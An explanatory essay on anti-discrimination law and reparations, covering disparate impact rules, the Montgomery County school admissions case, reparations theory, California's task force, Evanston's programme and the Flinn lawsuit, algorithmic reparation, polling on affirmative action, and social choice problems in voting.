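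The June withdrawal did not include the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. In October, the White House was reviewing the agency's proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Even if the agency rescinds the four-fifths rule, courts can still consider differences in selection rates, because the statute itself refers to disparate impact.

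Federal agencies have more power to end the disparate impact doctrine outside employment. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers programmes that receive federal money, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private people cannot sue to enforce its disparate impact regulations. When an agency repeals its regulation, there may be nobody left to enforce the doctrine. The Justice Department repealed its own in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026)), and the Education Department in July (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026)). A pupil at a school whose harsh disciplinary rule falls mostly on Black students has therefore lost more protection than a job applicant has.

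### The Montgomery County case

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide a case about neutral admissions rules, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). The case concerns four selective middle school programmes in Montgomery County, Maryland. Until 2017 the county chose pupils by grades, an aptitude test and teachers' recommendations. After a consultant's report drew attention to racial disparities, the county began comparing pupils' test scores with those of pupils from schools with similar poverty levels. It also gave less priority to pupils who had many able classmates at their local school. At one programme, the Asian American share of invitations fell from 45.6 percent to 31.5 percent.

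The county replaced this system with a lottery during the Covid pandemic, when it could not easily give the aptitude test in person. To enter the lottery, a pupil must score at or above the 85th percentile among pupils from schools with similar poverty levels. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Roper, Kieser and colleagues, 2026), written for parents challenging the policy, reports that a pupil from one of the richest schools must reach the 93rd percentile of the whole district in mathematics, compared with the 60th for a pupil from one of the poorest. Asian American pupils are concentrated in the richer schools.

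In *Brief in Opposition*, the county's lawyers, Barley, Sagar and McKay (2026), answer that the lottery takes no account of race and that the county adopted it because of the pandemic. They add that every pupil who qualifies gets advanced teaching, in one of the four programmes or at a local school. The trial judge found that the parents had not plausibly alleged a discriminatory purpose behind the lottery, though she had earlier allowed their case against the previous system to proceed.

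The relevant evidence depends on how a proxy is defined. School poverty is plainly a proxy if correlation alone is enough. If a proxy is defined by its function, the answer depends on whether a child who reaches the 60th percentile at a poor school has as much potential as one who reaches the 93rd at a rich school. The county could investigate that by following how admitted pupils perform. If a proxy is defined by intention, the answer depends on why officials chose the lottery and whether their reasons for the earlier system carried over to it. Morenoff, Shapiro and Burrus (2026) contend in *Amicus Brief*, which supports the parents, that officials designed the new policies "with an eye toward racial outcomes".

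The Supreme Court has taken up a narrower question. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit because Asian Americans still received at least their share of places relative to the applicant pool, as they had in Fairfax County. The parents want courts to consider evidence of purpose even when a group receives at least that share. They say appeals courts in New York and Philadelphia already do so, while the one in Boston agrees with the Fourth Circuit. The county disputes that the courts differ.

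A ruling for the parents would revive their lawsuit without deciding that the lottery is unlawful. It could also affect how courts treat disparate impact in employment, as Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* points out. In the city example, members of group A who lost places to the extra points have no case under the Fourth Circuit's test, because their group makes up 60 percent of the applicants and holds 66 percent of the places. If the parents win, those applicants could sue using the city's emails and minutes as evidence, and the city would have to explain why it chose poor districts.

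## Reparations for past wrongs

In disputes over affirmative action, schools and employers mostly compare applicants as they are today, while supporters of reparations measure equality from an earlier date. Reparations are payments or other measures owed for a past wrong, rather than help given for present need. Suppose again that one family seized another's field a generation ago. A council that wants to relieve poverty will help the dispossessed family's children only if they are poor, but one that wants to repair the seizure will help them even if they have since become rich.

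### Six choices in a reparations rule

The writer of a reparations rule must decide which wrong it repairs, who owes, who is owed, what form the repair takes, how much it is worth and whether the debt weakens with time. Three American examples differ on nearly all of these questions. In 1988 Congress compensated Japanese Americans whom the government had interned during the Second World War. In 2020 California set up a task force to propose reparations for African Americans. Evanston, a suburb of Chicago, pays Black residents and their descendants for past housing discrimination.

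| Choice | Japanese American redress | California task force | Evanston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which wrong | Wartime removal and internment | Slavery and later discrimination | Housing discrimination from 1919 to 1969 |
| Who owes | Federal government | State of California | The city, from a tax on cannabis sales |
| Who is owed | Internees still alive in August 1988 | Descendants of people enslaved in the United States, or of free Black people living there before the end of the 19th century | Black adult residents of those years and their descendants |
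| Form | Apology and cash | More than 100 proposals, including an apology and payments | Housing grants or cash |
| How much | $20,000 each | Left to the legislature | Up to $25,000 each |
| Whether the debt fades | No payment for internees who died before August 1988 | No limit on generations | Stops at great-grandchildren |

Small changes in method can greatly alter the amount owed. Suppose a slaveholder had taken $1,000 worth of a worker's labour by 1865. After 160 years of compound interest, the claim would be worth about $113,000 at three percent and about $11.2 million at six percent. In *From Here to Equality* (2020), William Darity and Kirsten Mullen avoid choosing an interest rate by measuring the debt as the present wealth gap between Black and white Americans. But this method also counts any part of the gap that has other causes.

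### Whether descendants can inherit a claim

The philosopher Bernard Boxill gave an early argument for inherited claims in *The Morality of Reparation* (1972). He argued that enslaved people had a right to the product of their labour, which slaveholders took and left to their heirs. The enslaved would have passed their rights on too, so their descendants now have a claim to part of what the slaveholders' heirs hold. Boxill added that whoever returns this wealth must admit that it was never rightfully theirs. A welfare payment of the same size would not be reparation, because a government can make it without this admission.

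It is hard to identify who owes reparations for slavery. Many slaveholding families lost their fortunes in the Civil War, and many Americans descend from people who arrived after it. Defenders of reparations usually answer that the government owes the debt, since it enforced slavery and still exists. Governments do honour obligations that old. The United States paid a Civil War veteran's daughter a monthly pension until she died in 2020, using taxes from people whose families had nothing to do with the war. This argument is less convincing for wrongs that private people committed without official help.

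If claims to reparations are inherited, they also differ in size. Everyone has 32 great-great-great-grandparents, or fewer if the same ancestor appears more than once in the family tree. Someone descended from one enslaved person in that generation inherits a much smaller claim than someone descended from thirty, but a flat payment gives both the same amount.

Robert Nozick, who is best known for opposing redistribution, also thought past wrongs could undermine present property rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received through voluntary transfers, however unequal the result. Because much property was not acquired in these ways, he added a principle of rectification, which requires estimating what people would have held if the injustice had not happened and transferring property to match that estimate.

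Nozick knew that the information would often be missing. He tentatively suggested organising society so that its worst-off group does as well as possible, as a rule of thumb that assumes this group's members are the most likely to descend from victims of serious injustice. The rule uses poverty as a proxy for an inherited claim, so it would miss rich descendants of victims and benefit poor people whose ancestors suffered no such injustice.

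Waldron argued in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that the problem may go beyond missing information. If nobody had seized the field, its owner might have farmed it well, sold it or gambled it away. The owner never got to make that free choice, so there may be no fact about what it would have been. Waldron also thought that entitlements can fade, because people's claims to land rest partly on its place in their lives, and others may have built their lives around it since.

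In his best-known argument, several groups in a dry region each own a waterhole. One group wrongfully takes water from its neighbour's hole although its own is full. A drought then dries up every hole except the neighbour's. Because the owners must now share their water with everyone, the changed circumstances have superseded the injustice, and the intruders are entitled to water that they had previously been stealing.

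Waldron's argument is strongest for land that many people now need, such as land that settlers took from indigenous peoples. It is weaker for unpaid wages, because a government can pay money without evicting anyone. Critics point out that a wrongdoer can gain by delaying until circumstances change. Waldron himself held that people who have more than a fair share today cannot use the argument to keep the excess. He also accepted symbolic payments, such as those to Japanese American internees, as public recognition of what had happened.

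### People who would not exist without the wrong

Compensation normally puts people where they would have been without the wrong. But slavery moved millions of people and affected who met whom and when they had children, so almost none of enslaved people's living descendants would have been born without it. They therefore have no better position to be restored to, and it is hard to say that slavery made them worse off. Derek Parfit analysed the general puzzle, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Christopher Morris applied it to past wrongs in the same year.

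Boxill's original argument survives this objection, because an heir doesn't have to show harm. If a borrower owes a woman $500 when she dies, her son can collect it even if his parents met only because of the loan.

George Sher and others reply differently, pointing to wrongs that happened after each descendant came into existence. Suppose a woman gained her freedom in 1865 and had a son in 1866. The government owed her compensation throughout his childhood, and its refusal to pay left him poorer than he would otherwise have been. Because he already existed, this harmed him and gave him a claim of his own. When the government also failed to pay him, it harmed his daughter, and so on down to the present.

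This reply works, but it may support only a small claim. If each generation would have passed on half of what it received, a debt of $100 would fall to about $3 after five transfers, before any interest. The size of the claim again depends on the interest rate and on guesses about how families would have behaved. Both replies are easier to apply when the wrong is recent. For example, a woman whom a bank turned away in Evanston in 1965 existed before the refusal and may still be alive.

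### Reparation as building something new

Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò avoids most of these calculations in *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022). He argues that slavery and colonialism built a world order that still distributes advantages and disadvantages much as it did under the empires. He sees reparation as building a just order in its place. He thinks history still matters because people and institutions that inherited more of the advantages should bear more of the burden. His proposals include unconditional cash transfers and money to help poorer countries cope with climate change.

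A government could begin this programme without tracing anyone's ancestors. But the programme resembles ordinary distributive justice, the fair sharing of benefits and burdens among people alive now. Suppose two villages are equally poor, one because a colonial company took its land and the other because of its soil. Táíwò can explain why the company's successors should pay, but it is less clear that he can explain why the first village should receive more than the second. Boxill can easily explain this, because on his view only the first village is owed a debt.

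Countries have not agreed on either approach. In March 2026, more than 120 countries voted for a United Nations resolution calling for reparations for the trafficking of enslaved Africans, according to WTTW News' *Evanston Reparations Leader Looks to Spread Local Approach to Other Communities* (2026). The United States, Israel and Argentina voted against it, and 52 countries abstained.

### California's choice of a lineage test

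On 29 March 2022, California's task force voted five to four to use a lineage test to decide eligibility for reparations. The test covered African American descendants of people enslaved in the United States and descendants of free Black people who lived there before the end of the 19th century.

Lisa Holder, a civil rights lawyer on the task force, had unsuccessfully proposed that its economists base their calculations on all of California's estimated 2.6 million Black residents while the public hearings continued. Supporters of the proposal argued that landlords, employers and police officers discriminate against Black people regardless of when their families arrived. Holder also thought the plan would need the support of all Black Californians, and some members felt it was too early to decide.

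Kamilah Moore, who chaired the task force, replied that a broader rule would wrong the direct descendants of people enslaved in the United States and depart from the law that created the task force. Shirley Weber, who wrote that law, had warned that including Black immigrants would leave very little for each descendant. Members who favored the narrower rule also expected a test based on genealogy to have a better chance in court than one based on race.

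The two sides wanted to repair different wrongs. If the wrong is slavery in the United States, a nurse who moved from Nigeria to Oakland in 2005 has no claim. If it is housing discrimination or unequal policing in California, she may have one, while someone who arrived from Ohio last month does not, even if their ancestors were enslaved.

The task force used a lineage test based on slavery to decide who was eligible, but it also calculated losses from other wrongs. Its economists estimated that housing discrimination had cost a Black resident $3,366 for each year lived in California between 1933 and 1977. By that estimate, a Jamaican immigrant who lived in Los Angeles from 1960 to 1977 lost about $57,000, but she would get nothing under the lineage test. The task force could have used a lineage test for slavery and a residence test for housing discrimination. This would have matched payments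 to losses more closely but made the scheme more complicated.

A lineage test also depends on records that officials often never made. In 1850 and 1860, federal census takers listed most enslaved people by age and sex under the slaveholder's name, without recording their own names. The 1870 census was the first to name most of them. A family can often trace its ancestors back to 1870 and then find no record of which of them were enslaved, or where.

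The second half of the definition makes eligibility much easier to prove. Every Black person in the United States was legally free after 1865, so an applicant with a Black ancestor in the 1870 or 1880 census qualifies without proof that anyone was enslaved. But the rule also covers descendants of a Black immigrant who arrived from Barbados in 1885. Having a Black ancestor in the country before 1900 is probably an accurate proxy for descent from enslaved people, since few Black immigrants came before then.

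The task force published its final report in June 2023. Since then the state has mostly enacted measures that acknowledge or investigate the wrong:

- The legislature formally apologised to Black Californians in 2024, as Harvey (2026), in *California Legislature Sends Historic Native American Apology Bill to Gov. Newsom’s Desk*, recalls.
- In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws to create a state bureau for descendants of American slavery and to fund research into how people could prove their descent.
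- On 30 September 2026 he signed a law that requires large companies to disclose past ties to slavery, the subject of CalMatters' *New California reparations law requires companies to disclose past profits from slavery* (2026).

The disclosure law concerns who owes reparations. *Gov. Newsom Finds Sneaky Backdoor Way to Advance Reparations* (Grimes, 2026), a hostile column, describes its terms. The law applies to businesses with more than $100 million in annual worldwide receipts that existed, or had a predecessor, by the end of 1964. They must search their records and report under oath whether they traded in enslaved people, insured them or accepted them as collateral. The first reports are due in January 2029 at the earliest, and only if the legislature provides the money. In *Asm. Isaac Bryan’s Bill on Corporate Slavery Ties* (San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, 2026), Bryan, the assemblymember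 who wrote the law, linked it to debates about "private and public responsibility" for slavery.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill that would have reserved at least a tenth of a home-purchase fund for descendants of enslaved people. In November 2026, KQED's *California Created the Nation's First Statewide Plan for Black Reparations* described the plan as a model for other states but still far from becoming reality in California.

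### The Evanston programme and *Flinn*

Evanston has gone further than California because its council chose to address a smaller and more recent wrong. According to HUD User, the federal housing department's research site, the council acknowledged in 2019 that the city had "allowed and perpetuated racial disparity" and cited zoning laws that restricted where Black people could live. It set up the Restorative Housing Program in 2021.

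The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint in Intervention of the United States of America* (2026) describes three groups of applicants. "Ancestors" are Black people who lived in Evanston as adults at any time between 1919 and 1969. "Direct descendants" are their children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren. People who suffered housing discrimination because of city policies after 1969 may also apply, but the city might not pay them until it has paid everyone in the first two groups.

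At first recipients could use the money only to buy or repair a home in the city or pay down a mortgage. In March 2023 the council added unrestricted cash. The city has approved at least 141 ancestors and 454 descendants, and it pays the descendants in random order. At $25,000 each, these 595 people would receive about $14.9 million. By June 2026 the city had paid out more than $7 million, according to *Trump’s DOJ asks judge to halt first reparations program in U.S. history* (Riddle, 2026).

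Six descendants of people who lived in Evanston between 1919 and 1969 sued the city in May 2024 in *Flinn v. City of Evanston*. They are not Black, and they claim race was the only thing that disqualified them. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, represents them. The city asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the six had never applied, had not said they owned property in Evanston and had sued too late.

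Judge John Kness refused to dismiss the case on 27 March 2026. He held that the six had alleged enough to sue without applying to the programme, because applying would have been futile if the city would have rejected them because of their race. He did not decide whether the programme is lawful. The Daily Northwestern (2026) reported that a city spokesperson promised to "vehemently defend" it.

On 16 June 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the suit against the city. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flinn v. City of Evanston* lists an order on that request on 15 October and the department's complaint the next day. Bilyk (2026) reports in *Feds OK to join discrimination lawsuit vs Evanston racial reparations program* that the judge let the department join. Nelson (2026) reports in *DOJ punches back after Illinois city moves to dismiss lawsuit* that by early November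 the city had signalled it would ask the court to dismiss the federal case, and the department was opposing dismissal.

WTTW News reports that Robin Rue Simmons, who led the campaign for the programme as a city councillor, is promoting its model in more than 100 other communities. Moore, the chair of California's task force, told the ABA Journal that the case would affect which programmes other places adopt.

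### A remedy and a violation

Suppose Evanston pays $25,000 to a Black woman who lived there in 1945 and nothing to a white woman who lived on the next street. If equality means putting people back where they would have been without discrimination, the payment is a remedy, and refusing it would leave the old inequality in place. The payment violates equality, however, if equality forbids officials to treat people differently by race.

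The Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, takes the first view, defending the programme as compensation for what people's own local government did to them or their ancestors. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon takes the second, calling the programme "race discrimination, pure and simple" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Justice Department Moves to Intervene in Race Discrimination Lawsuit*.

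The legal dispute is narrower. Even under the colour-blind reading, as courts now apply it, a government may use race to repair specific, unlawful discrimination if it has strong evidence that the remedy is necessary. The parties therefore disagree mainly about how closely the people who receive money must match the people the city harmed.

The eligibility rule can include people who were not harmed and exclude people who were. A Black man who moved to Evanston in 1968 and left a year later qualifies, whether or not he was harmed there. A white woman who had to live in the segregated area in 1940 because her husband was Black does not qualify as an ancestor, although he does. The department uses an example like hers in its complaint. It also points out that a historical report on the city's website describes official actions mostly between about 1920 and 1949, while the programme covers another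 twenty years.

Simmons answers that redlining, the refusal to lend or sell homes to Black families in better-off areas, harmed Black residents across the city throughout those fifty years. If officials and banks restricted every Black resident, there is little reason to make each one prove a separate injury. People whom a bank turned away in 1938 are unlikely to have kept the letter. Strictly requiring individual evidence would therefore favour a city that discriminated against all its Black residents and kept few records.

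Michael Bekesha, a lawyer for the six plaintiffs, told Riddle that earlier reparations compensated particular people for particular injuries, as with Japanese Americans. Internees did not have to prove what they had lost, but government records could confirm what the government had done to each of them. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld those payments against a challenge by Arthur Jacobs, a German American who had been held as a boy with his interned father. Congress had found that racial prejudice motivated the internment of Japanese Americans in particular, and the judges accepted this as a reason to pay them and not him.

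Evanston's case is strongest for elderly people who lived in the segregated area, and weakest for a great-grandchild who takes cash and has never lived in the city. The cash option weakened the city's position. When officials discussed it, the city's lawyer said that they lacked research to show that cash was a narrowly tailored remedy. After *Callais*, the city will probably struggle to defend the programme as it stands. It could improve its chances by admitting only people who had lived in the segregated area, whatever their race, though it would then have to turn away some Black applicants whom it has promised to repay.

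### Whether ancestry is a proxy for race

A lineage test seems to avoid this problem because it uses ancestry instead of race. The Supreme Court considered such a rule in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000). Hawaii let only "Hawaiians" vote for the trustees of an agency that managed programmes for them, and defined them as descendants of the people who lived on the islands in 1778. Harold Rice, a rancher whose family had lived in Hawaii since the 19th century, could not vote in these elections because none of his ancestors lived there in 1778.

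The Court ruled for Rice by seven votes to two. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "ancestry can be a proxy for race" and found that it was one here. The people of the islands in 1778 had shared physical features and a culture. Earlier drafts of the definition had referred to races, and legislators recorded that replacing the word with "peoples" had not changed the meaning. The rule excluded some people of the same race, but that did not help the state's case.

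Kennedy wrote in *Rice* that ancestry can be a proxy for race, which allows that it sometimes is not. A probate court asks about ancestry when someone dies without a will, and nobody regards this as racial classification, because descent is what makes someone an heir. If the descendants of enslaved people inherit a claim to a debt, as Boxill argued, a lineage test identifies the creditors in the same way. The test also separates people of the same race, since it excludes most of the roughly one in ten Black Americans who are immigrants. And because *Rice* was a voting case under the Fifteenth Amendment, it does not directly settle how a state may spend money.

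Opponents can reply that American slavery was racial, so almost everyone who passes the test is Black. They can also cite as evidence of motive that members of California's task force said they preferred lineage partly because it would stand up better in court. This resembles the evidence against Hawaii's legislators. The task force's definition includes the words "African American" and "Black", but California's 2025 bills avoided them and referred to direct descent from a person who had been subject to American chattel slavery.

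The answer therefore depends on what the payment is for. There is a reason to base eligibility on descent when the payment is for unpaid labour under slavery, and a descendant who looks white has the same claim as any other. That reason does not apply to a payment for present discrimination, so a court could fairly suspect that lineage was a proxy for race. Evanston cannot argue that it chose people by lineage rather than race, because eligibility under its rules depends on whether the ancestor was Black.

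### Algorithmic reparation

In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) propose repairing past wrongs by using automated decision systems to direct resources to people long denied them by institutions. They criticise the usual ways of making such systems fair, such as hiding protected traits from them or giving each group similar error rates. They think these methods assume that society already rewards people on merit, and so carry old inequalities forward.

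One of their examples is a recruitment tool that Amazon developed in 2014. The company left out applicants' gender, but trained the tool on ten years of its own employment data, most of it about men. The tool learned to prefer men and marked down applicants who had gone to a women's college or belonged to women's organisations. Amazon tried to correct this, but the tool kept using other proxies for gender, and the company abandoned it.

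*The Injustice of Fairness*, by Davis and Williams, proposes replacing fairness with a reparative approach rather than refining it. Developers of a reparative system would keep information about race, gender and their combinations, use it to find out who has been losing opportunities, and deliberately favour those people in decisions. They would also ask whether an institution should use software for the task at all.

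Suppose a bank lends to applicants who score at least 60 out of 100. One applicant scores 54, partly because banks refused to lend to her grandparents, so they had no house to pass on. A reparative system might add eight points and approve her. To choose that number honestly, the developers would have to estimate how she would have scored without the discrimination, which is Nozick's problem again, and they would have to do this for thousands of applicants.

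*Algorithmic Reparation* accepts that courts normally look for an identifiable wrongdoer, an identifiable victim and a link between them. It drops this requirement on the grounds that inequality usually works through many institutions at once. That is often true, but dropping the requirement removes what distinguishes reparations from other kinds of redistribution. The paper acknowledges that some theorists of structural injustice object to using the word this way. Táíwò's account faces the same difficulty. *Redress and worldmaking* (Zhang, 2023) notes that philosophers dispute the definition of reparations, and contrasts two approaches to reparations in housing algorithms. A tenant-screening company could pay the people its software wrongly rejected, which would be redress in the ordinary sense, or a city could use software to help create a fairer housing market.

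American limits on the use of race would also make the proposal unlawful for many employers and public agencies. Developers could use family history or neighbourhood instead, but they would then face the disputes over lineage and proxies. Hiding gender failed at Amazon, but that one case leaves open whether a reparative tool would have chosen good engineers and who gave the developers authority to decide which groups had a claim.

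Extra points can harm the person they are meant to help. If the bank's score accurately predicts who will repay, the applicant whose score the system raises from 54 to 62 is still short of money and may lose the house. A grant towards her deposit would repair more of the loss and reduce that risk. The three authors allow for such an answer, since they accept that some problems should be handled without the software.

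## Whether surveys and votes can choose the version

A drafter who doubts her authority to choose a version of equality could ask the public which one it wants. Pollsters have asked Americans about affirmative action, reparations and benefits for noncitizens, and people in several places have voted directly on affirmative action.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In 2018 Gallup asked, "Do you generally favor or oppose affirmative action programs for racial minorities?", without describing the programs. According to Gallup's *Affirmative Action and Public Opinion*, 61 percent were in favour and 30 percent opposed. The same year, respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, were asked about one form of affirmative action, but the question didn't use that term. It asked whether they were "for or against preferential hiring and promotion of blacks", and 72 percent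 were against.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found the same pattern when it compared nearly two dozen polls. It also found less opposition when the question mentioned the policy's purpose. When pollsters asked whether colleges should consider race without giving a reason, 65 to 74 percent of people said no. When they gave a reason, such as diversity, opposition fell to between 50 and 58 percent. The 50 percent figure comes from Pew Research Center's *More Americans Disapprove Than Approve of Colleges Considering Race, Ethnicity in Admissions* (2023), a survey of 5,079 adults. Pew asked about selective colleges that consider race "in order to increase the racial and ethnic diversity at the school". Half disapproved, 33 percent approved and 16 percent were not sure.

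After the Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023, more than two-thirds of adults told Gallup that the ruling was "mostly a good thing", including 52 percent of Black adults, as Inside Higher Ed reports. A January 2026 Napolitan News Service poll of 1,000 registered voters found that 58 percent wanted colleges to admit students solely on merit, while 27 percent wanted preferences to ensure racial diversity. People are more divided about race-neutral rules. Shortly before the ruling, the polling company YouGov asked whether state universities should have to accept everyone in the top tenth of their high school class, which brings in more Black students where schools are largely segregated. Fifty-one percent were in favor and 49 percent were against.

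Reparations are much less popular. In 2021, 30 percent of adults told the Pew Research Center that descendants of enslaved people should be repaid in some way, such as with land or money, and 68 percent said they should not. In YouGov's *Juneteenth and Slavery* (2026), 21 percent of 1,109 adult citizens said the government should "make cash payments to all Black Americans". Support rose to 28 percent for payments to "Black Americans who are descendants of slaves", and 44 percent wanted the government to apologise. Support also depends on the form of repair. In Verasight's *Ending racist policies is the most popular reparations proposal* (2025), 49 percent of 1,000 adults supported ending current racist policies as a kind of reparation, but 18 percent supported cash.

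YouGov's narrower wording resembles the lineage test that California's task force adopted. That wording was more popular even though 49 percent of respondents thought the legacy of slavery affects all Black Americans, and only 13 percent thought it affects just the descendants of slaves. Some people may therefore support payments to settle an inherited debt but not to compensate for present harm.

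Most people think noncitizens' eligibility for benefits should depend on legal status. In August 2024, 80 percent of adults told the Pew Research Center that immigrants living in the country legally should be eligible for state and local assistance. Only 20 percent said this about immigrants living in the country illegally, and 64 percent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic would exclude them. The questions did not mention length of residence or taxes, so we can't infer from the answers what people would decide about the cleaner who overstayed her visa.

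### Confusion or several versions at once

People who answer two similar questions differently may have misunderstood one of them, or they may hold more than one version of a value. One way to tell is to check whether a sensible person could give both answers.

Some answers contradict each other. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre set up by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,596 adults in April 2026 to whom the United States should automatically grant citizenship. It found that 65 percent said yes for "All children born in the United States", but 49 percent said yes for "Children born in the U.S. to parents who are in the country illegally". At least 16 percent of the sample therefore said yes for all children but did not say yes for this group. They had probably not thought of these children when they answered the general question. A legislature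 that relied on the 65 percent would enact a rule that only about half the public accepts.

Answers about affirmative action can also look inconsistent without being so. Gallup cites a 2019 Pew survey in which 75 percent of people thought it was important for companies to promote racial and ethnic diversity. Pew also found that 74 percent thought employers should consider only qualifications, "even if it results in less diversity in the workplace". These figures add up to 149 percent, so at least 49 percent of people must have given both answers. The two answers are consistent if people want more diverse workplaces but object to using race to get them. An employer could satisfy them by recruiting more widely. Regina Cuddeback, a 27-year-old Democrat in New York State, took a similar view of colleges. She told the Associated Press (2025) that she did not want race to count in admissions, but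 thought diversity programmes on campus were "completely fine".

Pew Research Center's 2023 survey suggests that the public is also drawn to both main readings of anti-discrimination law. Forty-nine percent of people said that considering race makes college admissions less fair, and 20 percent said it makes them more fair. But slightly more people called it good for equal opportunity (36 percent) than bad (31 percent). Someone can hold both views by judging fairness by how a college treats each applicant, and opportunity by how groups fare.

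The Cato Institute offers two explanations, that people may not know what affirmative action involves and that they value both diversity and fairness. The overlap in the 2019 survey is good evidence that about half the public has divided values. This does not help a drafter much, because people who hold two versions of the value have not said which should give way when an employer has recruited widely and still has few Black applicants.

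Ballot results, like poll results, can depend on how the question is worded. In 1996 California voters barred public bodies from giving "preferential treatment" by race or sex, and in 2020, 57 percent voted to keep the ban. When campaigners in Houston proposed a similar ban in 1997, the city council rewrote the ballot question to ask whether the city should end affirmative action, and about 55 percent voted against ending it. Houston's voters may also have differed from California's, but the council clearly expected the wording to matter.

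### Attitudes to software that favours a group

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how people judge software that applies one version of equality to everyone. The participants were US residents recruited online. In one experiment, 598 people read about a program that scores job applicants and recommends whom to interview. In the other, 595 read about a program that advises courts on whom to release on bail.

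The researchers randomly varied what participants read about the program. Some read that it treated similar people from all groups equally, some that it favoured historically marginalised groups, and some that it favoured historically privileged ones. A control group read nothing about how it treated different groups. Everyone then rated the program's fairness on a scale from 0 to 6, along with its objectivity and how much they trusted and supported it.

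For hiring, people rated equal treatment about 1.2 points fairer than favouring marginalised groups, which they rated 0.9 points fairer than favouring privileged groups. For bail, they rated both kinds of favouritism about equally badly. Politics made no difference to people's views of equal treatment. But in the hiring experiment, the more liberal people were, the more they trusted and supported a program that favoured marginalised groups. In the bail experiment, views split by race, with White participants rating such a program lower than other participants did.

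These divisions were fairly small. In the hiring experiment, the type of program accounted for roughly 14 to 19 percent of the variation in ratings, while differences in how people of different politics responded to each type accounted for only 2 or 3 percent. The researchers also told some participants that American employers or courts had long discriminated against marginalised groups, but this had no measurable effect on their ratings. When asked which groups were marginalised, liberals were more likely to mention several of the main ones, including racial minorities and people on low incomes. Lima and colleagues think this helps explain the disagreement, but they did not test whether changing people's beliefs about who is marginalised would change their ratings.

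The sample was two-thirds White and leaned liberal, so the averages may not hold for the whole country. A bigger problem is that the descriptions never specified a group or defined what made two applicants similar. People who would judge similarity by exam score alone and people who would add points for a poor district could both approve of treating similar applicants equally. The experiments therefore show wide agreement only on the concept.

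### When majorities contradict each other

Majorities can contradict each other even if every voter has a clear and consistent view. Suppose three voters must decide whether their state should pay reparations for an old wrong. They agree that it should pay only if the wrong created a debt for the state and a debt of that kind survives today.

| Voter | Did the wrong create a debt? | Would such a debt survive today? | Should the state pay? |
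|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ben thinks the debt lapsed when the last victim died. Carla thinks such debts never lapse, but that the state owes nothing because private people committed this wrong. Each of them is consistent, yet a majority accepts each reason for paying and a majority also refuses to pay. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma, building on work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager about courts with several judges.

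The state will pay if it holds votes on the two reasons, and refuse if it holds a single vote on payment. Voting on the reasons gives it a consistent position that it can explain to the victims' descendants. Voting on payment avoids imposing a result that two of the three voters oppose. Both procedures are defensible, so whoever designs the ballot decides whether anyone gets paid. In 2002 Pettit and Christian List proved that no method of counting can treat all voters alike, treat all propositions alike, and always give complete and consistent answers, whatever consistent views the voters hold.

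The problem can get worse as a proposal gains more parts. A reparations rule requires at least six choices. If 80 percent of voters accept the proposed choice on each, and their views on the six are unrelated, only about 26 percent will accept all of them (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). In practice, voters who accept one part tend to accept the others, so the share would be higher, but a proposal can still fail even if every part is popular.

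A similar difficulty arises when people rank several versions. Suppose the same three voters choose among the city's methods for hiring apprentices:

- Ana prefers the exam alone, then extra points for poor districts, then separate rankings for each racial group.
- Ben prefers extra points, then separate rankings, then the exam alone.
- Carla thinks the city should use race openly or not at all, so she prefers separate rankings, then the exam alone, then extra points.

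Two of the three prefer the exam to extra points, two prefer extra points to separate rankings, and two prefer separate rankings to the exam, so each method loses to one of the others. If the city holds a vote between two methods and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When there are three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into one group ranking can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings. It must rank one option above another whenever everyone does. The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Finally, no single person's ranking may always prevail.

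The theorem applies only to choices among three or more options. It does not show that democracy is arbitrary, as people sometimes think, or that majority preferences are usually circular. If the options lie along a line, such as from the least to the most use of race, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, a majority of an odd number of voters will always produce a consistent ranking. Carla causes the circle because she prefers both ends of the line to the middle. The theorem also has no bearing on which version of equality is correct. Its main lesson for a drafter is that when there are three versions, the order of voting may affect the result as much as the votes do.

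### Whether majority decision is fair

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron defends majority decision without relying on majorities being wise. He argues that people often need a common rule even when they disagree about which version of justice is correct. A coin toss would treat them equally but ignore their opinions. Majority decision counts everyone's opinion and gives each person as much weight as possible while weighting everyone equally. It also does not require the losers to pretend they have changed their minds.

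Waldron adds that giving the question to judges does not avoid voting, since judges who disagree also decide by majority vote. The justices decided *Plyler v. Doe*, the Texas schooling case, by five votes to four. If majority voting is a poor way to decide what equality requires, it is hard to see why it becomes a good one when only nine people vote.

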